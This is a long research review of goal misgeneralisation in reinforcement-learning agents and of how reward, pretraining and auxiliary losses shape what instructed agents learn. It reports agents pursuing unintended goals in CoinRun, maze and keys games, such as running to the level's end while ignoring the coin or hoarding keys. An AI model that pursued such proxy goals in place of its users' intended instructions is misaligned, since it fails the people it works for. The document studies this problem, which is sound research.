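CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The training levels had varied enough in layout to teach the agent to handle unfamiliar obstacles, but on every one of them the agent would have earned the same reward for following "get the coin" as for following "get to the end."

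The researchers then retrained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly improved how often the agents went for the coin, and larger shares helped further. With 2% of levels changed, a policy that always runs to the end would lose less than 2% of its return, since it sometimes hits the coin by accident. A small penalty can evidently be enough to change what agents learn. This counts against treating the ε bound as a forecast that networks will learn any shortcut that loses little return. Shah and colleagues found something similar when they repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. After training with coins spread over the last fifth of the level, their agent collected coins placed anywhere.

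Other shortcuts were harder to remove. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it later went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. They then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around the corner. Agents did better as the region grew, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large. An agent can therefore keep a wrong reading that its training has contradicted, so the problem is not limited to readings that earn exactly the same reward in training.

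In a third game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could earn more by collecting every key. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory at the top of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to value keys partly because it encountered them more often than rewards.

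The CoinRun agent, trained with an actor-critic method, also learned two different wrong goals from the same rewards. Its actor (the policy) learned something like "go right", and its critic learned something like "get to the end wall". The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there.

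### Monsters and trees

Shah and colleagues give further cases in which the reward was correct. In one grid world, an agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no reward but destroy one monster each. Some agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around and shields were useful. In 200-step test episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields instead of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had encountered rooms without monsters, and they switched to apples as intended.

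The short-episode agents' behaviour fell between "always prefer shields" and the intended rule. An agent may thus learn a blend of readings, which a test that offers only two alternatives would miss.

In another grid world, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each tree it chops, and trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. The agent learned continuously, with no separate test phase. As it got better at chopping, it stripped most of its worlds bare and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. Until the trees ran out, chopping faster had always earned more reward, so the rewards had not distinguished "chop as fast as possible" from "chop sustainably". More reward did eventually correct the agent, which supports those who expect further experience to resolve such ambiguities. But when the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero,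 the agent drove the trees extinct and could not recover.

The agent that followed a misleading partner from sphere to sphere is a less pure example of training on reward alone, because it was also trained to predict where the partner was. But nobody set out to produce its behavior, whereas Shah and colleagues designed many of their other examples to show the effect. They acknowledge that designed examples provide little evidence of how common the effect is.

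### Readings nobody listed

The competing readings so far, such as "coin" and "end of the level", are ones a person might name. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found one that few people would think of. They simplified the maze in which Langosco and colleagues' agent, after training on a yellow line, had preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They then trained more than 1,000 agents, changing only the random seed within each experiment. The seed set the network's starting weights and the training mazes.

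Most agents again preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, but others trained the same way still chose the gem. The difference seems to come from which color channel each agent relied on. Digital images have separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is bright in both red and green, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line through either. To an agent that relied on the green channel, a green line looked much like the yellow line it had trained on. In a version with black backgrounds, the strength of agents' preference for green lines over red ones accounted for 56% of the variation in their choices between the gem and the red line.

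"Bright in the green channel" is neither a colour nor a shape in the ordinary sense, so a designer who carefully built rooms to separate colour words from shape words might never have checked for it. The table of readings for "red ball" is similarly incomplete, because it lists only rules that are easy to put into English.

A second difficulty is that retraining with a new seed may change what an agent pursues, in which case a successful test of one agent is only partial evidence about the next one trained by the same procedure. In a further experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

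### Predicting what an agent will go for

Brown and Young tried to model what determines which reading an agent learns when reward doesn't settle it. They trained each agent for 3 million steps to reach one object in a maze, and trained some for another 3 million steps to reach a different object. The main analysis covers 108 agents, each with its own sequence of goals built from three colours and four shapes. After training, they offered every agent all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects and recorded which object in each pair it reached first. Some of these objects had a colour or shape that had never been a goal.

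These agents chose fairly consistently between two objects, even though they had never had to make such a choice in training. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. The scores then correctly identified the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure measures how consistent an agent's choices are with one another, not how well they can be predicted from its training.

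The choices also followed patterns. Shape generally outweighed colour, though an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red to diamonds. The cross was the strongest feature, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, was the weakest. Early goals persisted, and an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still went for blue things and diamonds. Early goals could also interfere with later ones. An agent that moved from a red diamond to a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

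To predict such preferences from an agent's training history, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, *w*, and simulates how training would change them. A vector φ describes each object, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 elsewhere. The value of the object to the agent is

v = φ · S*w*

and the chance that the agent goes to it when nothing else is on offer is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). The matrix S is the same for all agents. It captures how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature spills over to others. Simulated training on a goal moves *w* by gradient ascent until the goal's value reaches a fixed level, 1/τ. If the numbers start at *w*₀, they end near

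*w* = *w*₀ + [ (1/τ − φ · S*w*₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖² ] Sᵀφ

The numerator is the gap between the value the goal needs and the value it already has. This accounts for the red cross, because an agent trained on a red diamond already values a red cross for being red. The gap is therefore small, and training stops before the cross shape gains much value.

Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 numbers to 298 agents, some of which had also trained with distractors. The method picked the preferred object in 88% of pairs when it predicted all three outcomes (reaching either object or neither), and in 79% when "neither" was left out. A version that used only the last goal scored 77% and 72%, so earlier goals matter too. A version that ignored the order of the goals did almost as well as the full method, so order seems to matter less overall, although it has clear effects when two goals share a feature. A model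 fitted only to agents with one goal also predicted the choices of agents with two goals better than the alternatives did.

These results are evidence against the idea that behaviour outside training is unpredictable. But they are compatible with the main argument, because the regularities come from the network and the order of events, not from any reward for choosing correctly between the test objects. The results also rest on one type of network, one training algorithm and one seed per training history, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can change what an agent prefers.

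### From one goal to many instructions

None of the agents in these demonstrations received instructions. Each had a single goal at a time, which the designers expressed only through reward. How much the demonstrations show about agents that do receive instructions depends on which part of the argument is being considered.

The same argument holds fully for agents that follow instructions. The equality J(π₁) = J(π₂) applies to pairs of observations and instructions, and an instruction that always appears with the same kind of object is as ambiguous as a single goal. The closest test is Hill and colleagues' experiment with "dax", because their agent followed instructions but saw black objects and pencils only when they were paired with that word.

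The measured preferences carry over much less well to agents that follow instructions. An agent with one goal can depend on whichever feature is easiest to learn and ignore the rest. An agent that must find red things in one episode and balls in the next needs both features, and it must use the instruction to determine which one counts. If its instructions also include "red key" and "blue ball", a fixed preference for crosses or for red will reduce its reward. Hill and colleagues reversed their agent's preference by changing its vocabulary, so the preference strengths that Brown and Young estimated in mazes are a poor guide to how an instructed agent will interpret its next word.

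The effects of early training are harder to judge. Instructed agents usually practise many instructions side by side, which should make one goal less likely to block another. But some designers introduce words in stages, and an early word could then block a later one, much as red blocked the cross. Early training could also help, as practice on single words helped the agents that went on to learn colour and shape pairs. Brown and Young did not test their method on instructed agents, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

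Instructions make common words less ambiguous by using them in many contexts, but they leave the rest of the vocabulary ambiguous. Experimenters can make sure that "red" and "ball" each occur in thousands of different rooms. In ordinary language, though, most words are rare, and a rare word may come up in training with only one kind of object. If "crimson" has only been used for a particular ball, it is as ambiguous to the agent as "dax", however well the agent understands "red".

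### Undetermined but not necessarily wrong

The main reply is that a learner can get the meaning right even when its evidence also fits other meanings, as people often do. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or some part of the rabbit, and pointing won't settle which. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) lists biases that psychologists have proposed to explain how children learn words despite this ambiguity. Children tend to assume that a new word names a whole object, that an object has only one such name, and that things of the same shape share it. A network with suitable biases could learn the right meanings in the same way.

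Hill and colleagues' agent lifted a helicopter when told to, although no reward had determined what it should do in response to that instruction. Another of their agents, which had practised negation with only six words, often made mistakes when instructions negated new words. Reward left the correct behaviour undetermined in both cases, so underdetermination alone cannot predict which agent would fail. Shah and colleagues accept this. Their account implies only that both outcomes are possible, and they expect inductive biases to make one much more likely in practice.

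A preference for simple rules sometimes favours the intended reading. Ngo and colleagues point to InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with human feedback to follow instructions in English and that also followed instructions in French. "Follow instructions" may be a simpler rule to represent than "follow instructions in English". Yet Carta and colleagues' Flan-T5, rewarded in English, did worse than random actions at navigation in French. Both models were trained on a great deal of text before receiving any reward, so neither result isolates what reward contributes. Together they show that one model can generalise as intended despite a gap in its training, while another with a similar gap does not.

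In CoinRun, the easier rule to learn was the wrong one. A network's biases help only when the intended concept is also the one it learns most easily, and designers often discover a mismatch by watching the agent fail. They can change the biases to some extent. Image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tend to classify images by shape, and Hill and colleagues attribute this more to the collection's many shape-based categories than to the type of network. A designer could likewise teach an agent shape words first, so that it takes new words to be about shape. This would suit most names of objects, but it would mislead the agent when a new word names a colour.

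Shah and colleagues also suggest keeping several of the functions that fit the training data and asking a person whenever their outputs differ. A designer could train ten agents on "find the red ball" with different seeds and have them stop for help if some went to a red box and others to a blue ball. The method works only if the agents' biases differ. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, agents would often have split between the green line and the yellow gem. Between the red line and the gem, most would have chosen the gem, so a designer who had meant the line would have received little warning.

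## The case that meaning must come from pretraining on text

When several interpretations of an instruction fit the rewards, the network's own biases determine which one it learns. One remedy is to give the network better biases before training on reward begins, and some researchers look for them in text. A language model that learns to predict words across a huge collection of writing comes to represent "mug" and "cup" as similar and "crimson" as a kind of red. On this view, reward only has to tie some words to sights and movements, because the relations between words that the model has already learned extend those ties to the rest of the vocabulary.

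The weaker form of this claim is that pretraining helps an agent handle words and phrasings that were not in its reward training. The stronger form is that an agent cannot learn reliable concepts from reward without pretraining. Some agents that started from random weights learned to lift, put and negate, which is evidence against the stronger claim. But those agents received only template instructions, so the stronger claim is more plausible for the language people actually use.

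### A frozen text encoder

Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) tried a simple form of the idea in *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*. Their method, SHIFTT, starts with a language encoder already trained on text and uses reward to train the rest of the agent, including its vision, on template instructions. It then tests the agent on instructions that people typed in their own words. The encoder was BERT, which turns each word or word fragment into 768 numbers that depend on the surrounding words. The researchers kept BERT's weights fixed because they expected the many updates needed to learn a motor skill to overfit it to the templates.

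In the harder of two tasks, the room held three small objects, a bed and a tray, and every training instruction had the form "Put a mug on the tray". Putting the right object on the right surface earned a reward of 1, and a wrong placement ended the episode with a reward of 0. To collect test instructions, the researchers showed people a red object and a white surface and had them ask for the object to be put on the surface without mentioning the colours. These instructions used 180 different words, compared with 19 in training, and included typing errors and misidentified objects. In separate tests, the researchers kept the template and swapped in synonyms, such as "cup" for "mug" or "bunk" for "bed".

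| Language encoder | Training instructions | Synonym for object | Synonym for surface | Both synonyms | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words, no pretraining | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Word fragments, no pretraining, typing errors in training | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| BERT, outputs averaged | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| BERT plus a learned attention layer | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
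| BERT plus a learned attention layer, typing errors in training | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Placing a random object on a random surface has a success rate of 0.17. The synonym results are the best evidence for the position. The agents never learned from reward what to do about "cup", but BERT represents "cup" much as it represents "mug", so what they learned for "mug" carried over to "cup". Context also helped, because the agent's score fell to 0.57 with a synonym for the object and 0.36 with two synonyms when the researchers used only the word vectors from BERT's input layer, which are the same in every sentence.

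The last column, which covers instructions written by people, gives weaker support for pretraining. Plain BERT scored lower there than an encoder with no pretraining that was trained on instructions containing typing errors. Each letter in those instructions had a 1% chance of being replaced by a neighbouring letter on the keyboard. Adding these errors to the training of the BERT agent with the attention layer raised its score from 0.43 to 0.70. The best result therefore needed both pretraining and a more varied training set, which partly supports the argument for variety.

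In the easier task, the agent had to find and lift one of two objects, and guessing scored 0.50. Pretraining added little on people's own descriptions, where the best BERT agent scored 0.76 and the best agent without pretraining scored 0.70. It added more on synonyms (0.77 against 0.64).

Hill and colleagues also had five people carry out instructions in the same rooms. The people scored 0.75 on finding and 0.69 on putting, about the same as the best agents, partly because some instructions were ambiguous or wrong. This rough comparison does not show that the agents understand English as well as people do. The synonym tests changed only nouns, and the researchers left instructions with a range of verbs for later work.

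### A language model that chooses the actions

In SHIFTT, the language model only reads the instruction. In 2023, Carta and colleagues made the language model the whole policy, in a method they called GLAM. The Flan-T5 model they used was small even then, and the results now matter mainly as history. They are still useful because the researchers changed one part of the language at a time.

The agent acted in BabyAI-Text, a version of the BabyAI grid world that describes each view in words, for example "You see a yellow box 2 steps left and 1 step forward". At each step, the model received a prompt containing the six possible commands, the goal, the last three descriptions and the last two actions. It did not write an answer. Instead, the researchers computed how probable the model found each command as a continuation of the prompt:

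P(*a* | *p*) = ∏ⱼ P(*w*ⱼ | *p*, *w*₁, …, *w*ⱼ₋₁)

Here *p* is the prompt and *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the pieces of text that make up command *a*, such as "turn left". The policy is the six results rescaled to add up to 1. The model's initial preferences thus come from text. When the goal was to go somewhere, it gave high probability to turning and moving, and little to dropping things, before it received any reward.

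Training used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far a single update can change the action probabilities. The model played in 32 rooms at once, each with eight distractors, and an output added to the model estimated the return. The agent received a reward only when it succeeded, and the reward was larger if it succeeded sooner. Unlike in SHIFTT, training could change every weight in the language model. By the end, the agent had mastered going to objects and picking them up, but it could not reliably find the right key and unlock a door.

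The version that kept only Flan-T5's word embeddings had learned very little by the end of training, and on the simplest task it learned at about the same pace as a version with entirely random weights. A conventional agent that received the grid as symbols instead of sentences reached nearly 40% success. These results show that pretraining makes learning much faster, but not that the other agents would have failed with more practice.

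It is less clear which part of the pretraining helped. In one variant, Carta and colleagues kept the whole pretrained network but replaced its word outputs with six new action outputs. This agent took about 250,000 steps to outperform the agents without pretraining. Much of the early advantage therefore depended on the commands being words the model could already produce. In another test, they swapped the effects of "turn left" and "turn right". The agent did worse at first but then learned about as fast as usual. Knowing which way is left evidently contributed little to its speed, and a general ability to find the relevant facts in a paragraph may have contributed more.

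### Names carried over, commands did not

The researchers ran each of two trained copies of the model for 1,000 episodes on each altered version of the game. The table gives average success rates.

| Change at test | Reward-trained Flan-T5 | Untrained Flan-T5 | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, mixed tasks | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| New nouns, such as "tree" | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Invented names, such as "faze dax" | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
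| Two pick-ups in sequence | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Synonyms for the commands | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| None, going to an object | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Going to an object, commands in French | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Going to an object, everything in French | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Carta and colleagues describe a 13% drop with invented names in their main text, but their appendix figures, which this report uses, show almost none. Either way, the agent performed well. It also scored 0.87 both when the goal was an object that had appeared in training only as a distractor and when unfamiliar adjectives replaced the colour words.

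This success is weaker evidence about meaning than it may seem. The new name appeared both in the goal and in the description of the room, so an agent told to go to the faze dax could find "faze dax" in the description and read off how many steps away it was, without knowing anything about the object. This skill is useful, and the researchers wanted the agent to rely on the layout rather than the objects' identities, but it differs from recognising a cup by sight after learning about mugs.

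When synonyms replaced the commands, however, the agent did no better than if it had chosen actions at random. The difference probably comes from what varied in training. The objects changed from episode to episode, so no particular name could predict the right action. The six commands never changed, and every update raised or lowered the probability of those exact words. Carta and colleagues also attribute the drop to overfitting to the vocabulary of the actions. They note that the trained model beat the untrained one on the synonyms, but the uncertainty on the trained model's score is ±0.12, as large as the score.

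In French, the trained and untrained models failed equally, so reward training did not remove an ability the model already had. An agent that moves at random sometimes reaches the target by luck, so a score of 0.02 suggests that the models kept repeating a few unhelpful commands. But when only the commands were in French, the trained model did worse than the untrained one. The researchers suggest that what the agent learns does not transfer when too many familiar words change at once.

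Carta and colleagues also compared reward with behavioural cloning on the task of going to an object. They trained one Flan-T5 model by reward for 400,000 steps and two others to imitate 400,000 recorded steps, taken either from the reward-trained agent or from a scripted bot that always succeeds. The reward-trained model scored 0.82 with familiar names and 0.74 with invented ones. The model that imitated the bot scored 0.73 and 0.63, and the one that imitated the agent scored 0.69 and 0.70. Carta and colleagues conclude that reward made the model less sensitive to new names than imitating the bot did. Drops of 0.08 and 0.10 are too close to support that, since the cloned models' scores are uncertain by 0.07 or 0.08, and the model that imitated the agent did not drop. The reward-trained model's higher overall scores are better evidence for reward.

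All these uncertainties are probably too small, because the researchers estimated them from two training runs with a formula that works well only for many runs. Their budget limited the number of runs, since the project used almost 19,000 hours on high-end processors.

### Overfitting to the prompt

The overfitting extends beyond the commands. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024), Aissi, Romac and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, wrote four prompts with the same information. The first put each item on its own line, the second changed the order, the third wrapped the items in tags and the fourth was ordinary prose. They trained language models by reward on the first prompt, in BabyAI-Text and in a second text world about household chores.

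In the household world, two sizes of Flan-T5 succeeded more than 90% of the time with the training prompt, up from at most 45% before training. With a different prompt, success fell by roughly 30% in the worst cases. Aissi and colleagues call this prompt overfitting, and they also found it in larger models, including one with 7 billion parameters. Reordering the items in a prompt or putting tags around them does not change what any instruction means, so an agent that relied on meaning alone would have performed equally well after these changes.

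The models' internal codes suggest that the problem starts before reward training. The researchers measured how similar two codes were on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Codes for different situations in the same format scored above 0.99, while codes for the same situation in two formats scored between 0.37 and 0.56. These scores were almost the same before and after reward training, so the models already sorted prompts by format and reward did not correct this.

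Rewarding the model on all four prompts evened out its performance, though it no longer reached the peak it had reached with one prompt. The remedy that worked better was an extra loss that pulls the codes for the same situation together:

C = E[ max( ‖zᵢ(x) − zⱼ(x)‖² − ‖zᵢ(x) − zᵢ(x′)‖² + 1, 0 ) ]

Here zᵢ(x) is the code for situation x in format i, and x′ is a different situation. The loss is zero when the codes for one situation in two formats are closer together than the codes for two situations in one format, by at least 1. The model still earned reward only with the first prompt. The following results are from the household world, using a fifth format not used in training.

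| Model | Reward on four prompts | Reward on one prompt plus the extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 78 million parameters | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Flan-T5, 780 million parameters | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion parameters | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The extra loss also improved answers to questions about the household world. Accuracy at counting objects was 0.09 before training, 0.13 after reward training on one prompt, 0.25 after reward training on four and 0.52 with the extra loss. Reward alone had taught the models to act well in that world, but they still could not describe it. This result is awkward for the pretraining position, which holds that models already have the relations between words from pretraining. The largest gain came from the extra loss, a signal distinct from both reward and text prediction, which showed the model which prompts mean the same thing.

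### Leaving the language model alone

Another way to avoid overfitting is to stop reward from changing the language model at all, as SHIFTT did. Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023) did this with the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA in *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks*, which provides some of the strongest evidence for the position. They froze LLaMA and a pretrained vision network and trained only two small connecting parts. One converts the camera image into vectors that LLaMA can process alongside the words. The other converts LLaMA's output into a choice among 70 ready-made skills, such as picking up an apple or opening the fridge. Both learned from reward alone, on 150,000 household instructions.

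The researchers then tested the agent on 1,000 new instructions in unfamiliar houses. Some reworded a familiar task, for instance by calling an apple "the round red fruit". Others required new behaviour, such as putting away all the apples or first checking whether the fridge was open.

| Agent | All new instructions | Reworded tasks | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen LLaMA with trained connections | 42% | 38% | 45% |
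| Similar network from random weights | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| LSTM agent with instructions encoded by Flan-T5 | 25% | 23% | 28% |
| ChatGPT, with no training and no camera | 22% | 21% | 23% |

Most of the trained agents completed nearly all of the training instructions, so the differences reflect how well they generalised. The network that started from random language weights also needed about ten times as many steps to learn. But it had only 2 billion parameters, so the comparison can't separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of size. Size seems to matter, since a LLaMA with 13 billion parameters scored 4 points higher than the one with 7 billion.

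How the language model connects to the rest of the agent matters even more. When Szot and colleagues fed LLaMA's internal codes to an LSTM, the agent could not use the knowledge in them and succeeded on 2% of new instructions. Even the best agent failed on more than half of the new instructions. It did worse on rewordings than on new behaviour, although rewording is where a language model should help most, perhaps partly because some of the rewordings were demanding, such as a request for a snack from someone who wants "something sweet and healthy".

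SuperIgor, the system in *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning*, separates language from action more completely. A language model with 14 billion parameters turns each instruction into a list of steps in standardised wording. A second network, which learns by reward to carry out the steps, reads only the current step and never the instruction. In this crafting game, the agent succeeds only if it achieves every requested goal and no others.

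After two rounds of training, the agent succeeded on 21% of the training instructions that combined several goals, 20% of their paraphrases, and between 12% and 17% of new combinations of familiar goals. Its robustness to paraphrasing comes mainly from the planner, which can translate different wordings into the same steps before passing them to the reward-trained network. Agents that processed the instructions with a frozen, pretrained encoder, much as in SHIFTT, succeeded on only 8% of the combined training instructions, so a pretrained encoder evidently does not make up for a task that is hard to learn from rare rewards.

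### A larger model in unfamiliar games

The SIMA Team (2025) worked at a much larger scale in *SIMA 2*. Their Google DeepMind agent, built on a version of the Gemini model, plays commercial video games with a virtual keyboard and mouse. Its game training used mostly recordings of people playing, along with some examples to which another Gemini model had added reasoning and dialogue. Reinforcement learning came last, with rewards for completing tasks and for correct answers about the scene, so the agent's successes can't show what reward contributes by itself.

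The SIMA 2 results show how far pretrained knowledge can reach. The team kept two games out of training. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 of the 50 types tested, while its predecessor managed two. In ASKA, a Viking survival game, the predecessor could do little beyond opening the map or picking up an object right next to it, and SIMA 2 did over 10% better. The predecessor had learned language entirely from annotated gameplay, so its vocabulary was limited to what appeared there. SIMA 2 can act on "Go to the house colored like a ripe tomato" by reasoning that the house must be red. But the two agents also differ in size, training data and the use of reinforcement learning, so the improvement does not measure the effect of pretraining alone.

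Pretraining alone was also far from sufficient. Without training on gameplay, Gemini models succeeded on 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks in the training games, even after considerable work on the prompts. This fits the position that text supplies the relations between words and some other training ties them to action.

The SIMA Team also report that the agent follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all of its gameplay data was in English. This is the opposite of the Flan-T5 result. The team gives examples but no success rates, so it is unknown how much performance drops, if at all, from English to French.

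### From one language to another

Work on reasoning provides better measurements. Researchers reward language models for correct answers in one language and test them in others. The language a model reasons in complicates these tests. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) notes that reasoning in the user's language is easier for that user to read, but reasoning in English or a mixture of languages often gives more accurate answers. During reward training, the model's reasoning may drift towards the language that dominated its pretraining.

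Gains from reward seem to carry over to other languages better than gains from demonstrations. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) compares training on reward with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. Across ten languages, the reward-trained models scored higher by an average of 17.5 to 25.2 points, depending on the language of training. On some other benchmarks, the supervised models often got worse in other languages while the reward-trained models still improved. However, in *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), models trained with reward in Chinese consistently performed worse than those trained with reward in English.

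These studies mostly concern problems whose answer is the same in every language, and the models could already read the questions. The models transferred a way of reasoning, but they did not learn the meaning of any word from reward. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) comes closer to testing instruction following. Its models had to call software tools and fill in the details in the user's language. Reward-trained models applied this rule to other languages more consistently than fine-tuned ones, and the paper concludes that they had learned an abstract rule rather than the surface forms of particular languages.

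The French failure of 2023 does not generalize to all training on reward. The later models had more capacity and broader pretraining, and they wrote free text, whereas Flan-T5 had to choose among six fixed commands. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, and an agent that acts in a scene may still behave more like Flan-T5.

### Does pretraining only move the question?

Critics reply that this position explains one uncertain concept by another. If "red" comes from pretraining, the explanation depends on how reliable the pretrained "red" is. Many different networks could also learn to predict text, and training on that task can favour the wrong similarities, as when models sort prompts by layout. Even for single words, the match with human judgement is loose, and BERT's context-free word vectors correlate at 0.49 with people's ratings of word similarity.

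The problem grows when a pretrained model also supplies the reward. In another experiment by the SIMA Team, Gemini proposed tasks in ASKA and scored videos of the agent's attempts from 0 to 100. The team then trained the agent on its own scored attempts, and the scores rose steadily. The team had adjusted the scoring instructions so that Gemini's scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos. But if Gemini is wrong about what counts as going "near" something, the agent will learn that error along with the task.

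Reward training can also damage what the model already knew. Flan-T5 scored lower with French commands after training, which is one small sign of this. The SIMA 2 team tested for this more broadly by comparing the agent with the Gemini model it started from on ordinary benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Change after demonstrations | Change after demonstrations and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | −4.0% | −8.4% |
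| Competition mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Graduate-level science | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The SIMA Team call these losses modest, which understates the losses in mathematics and science. Most of the loss in those two subjects came before the reward stage, which partly reversed the loss in mathematics. The benchmarks do not test whether the model understands what instructions mean, so they show only that training on games can erode other knowledge. Developers of robot policies take a similar risk when they fine-tune a pretrained model by reward.

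Freezing the language model prevents this damage, but text alone cannot teach the agent what the things that words refer to look like. In SHIFTT, BERT supplied the similarity between "mug" and "cup", while the agent learned the link between "mug" and the sight of a mug entirely from reward. It could therefore still misread the word in the same ways as before, and pretraining would extend the mistake to related words. If every mug in training had been black, the agent could have learned to fetch black things when told to fetch a mug, and would then have done the same when told to fetch a cup. Hill and colleagues avoided this particular error by giving the objects random colours.

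Vision-language models such as Gemini have already linked many words to images, so a model of this kind would probably start with the intended reading of "red ball". But if every red thing in its reward training were a ball, the reward would not stop it from drifting towards "anything red". SHIFTT, GLAM and the frozen LLaMA agent were all tested on new words or new tasks, but none was trained on instructions with two equally rewarded readings and then tested on a scene that separated them. It is therefore uncertain how well a pretrained concept would survive such training.

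## The case for other training signals or built-in structure

Besides pretraining, there are other ways to supplement reward. Some researchers add another training signal, such as a prediction task, a written explanation of each reward, or examples of finished tasks. Others build the network so that certain wrong readings of an instruction are hard to learn. Both groups think reward alone carries too little information about what an instruction means.

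An agent trained only on reward may earn it so rarely that it learns nothing, or earn it often while learning the wrong concept. Another training signal that solves the first problem may not solve the second, so it matters which one each experiment solved.

### Predictions that get learning started

The agent that Hermann and colleagues trained in a 3D room learned nothing from reward alone. Each episode placed it the same distance from two objects and gave it one of 59 words for a shape, colour, pattern, relative size or relative shade. It received a reward of 1 for picking the right object and −1 for picking the wrong one. Reward came at most once per episode, which lasted up to 300 steps, while a new camera image came at every step. The researchers added prediction tasks so that the agent could learn from the images too.

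The agent had four tasks: it predicted the next image, predicted the words of the instruction, and did two tasks that reused past rewards. In reward prediction, the agent replayed the moments before a past reward and guessed whether the reward was positive. In value replay, it got extra practice at estimating the return. The agent with all four tasks learned fastest.

The reward-only agent never learned any meaning for its instructions, so its failure does not show whether reward would have taught it a wrong one.

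Agents that did learn also passed several tests of generalisation. Hermann and colleagues trained them on about 90% of the possible pairs of colour and shape, then tested them on the rest. Both objects in each test room matched held-out pairs, so an agent could not succeed by rejecting the familiar one. The agents understood the new pairs even when they had never heard the words on their own. They applied "larger" and "smaller" to new shapes almost perfectly, and "lighter" and "darker" to new colours less well but clearly above chance. But there was no successful reward-only agent to compare them with, so these tests cannot show that the prediction tasks corrected a misreading.

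Word prediction can even be ambiguous in the same way as the reward. If the red objects in training are also the only round ones, an agent that predicts "red" whenever it sees something round will always be right.

A more recent prediction task is designed to help agents tell instructions apart. In *DAIL*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied offline training, in which an agent learns from recorded episodes and their rewards without acting. In a small grid with ten possible goals, each instruction was an arbitrary number that a hidden table assigned to a goal. A standard offline algorithm did well with fewer than 16 instructions, but its success fell sharply as the number rose towards 512, when the 1,024 recorded episodes provided only about two per instruction. Doubling the size of the network did not prevent the drop.

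Their method estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average, and adds an objective that matches episodes to instructions. Training maximises

E[ log σ(f(τ, l⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(τ, l⁻))) ]

where τ is a recorded episode, l⁺ is its own instruction, l⁻ is an instruction drawn at random, and f measures how similar the network's codes for the two are. The function σ turns that similarity into a number between 0 and 1. On BabyAI tasks outside the training distribution, the full method succeeded 81.7% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the standard algorithm. The gain was largest on putting one object next to another, where success rose from 27.6% to 49.1%.

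These figures combine the effects of both changes. The agent learns something about meaning from the matching objective only if the recorded behaviour depended on the instruction. In that case, some of the meaning comes from whoever produced the recordings.

### Explanations that pick out one feature

*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021) addressed the second problem, in which the agent earns reward but learns the wrong concept. Its agents had to find the odd one out among four objects, such as the only green one. They received no instructions. Language was only something for them to predict during training, and the tests did not use it.

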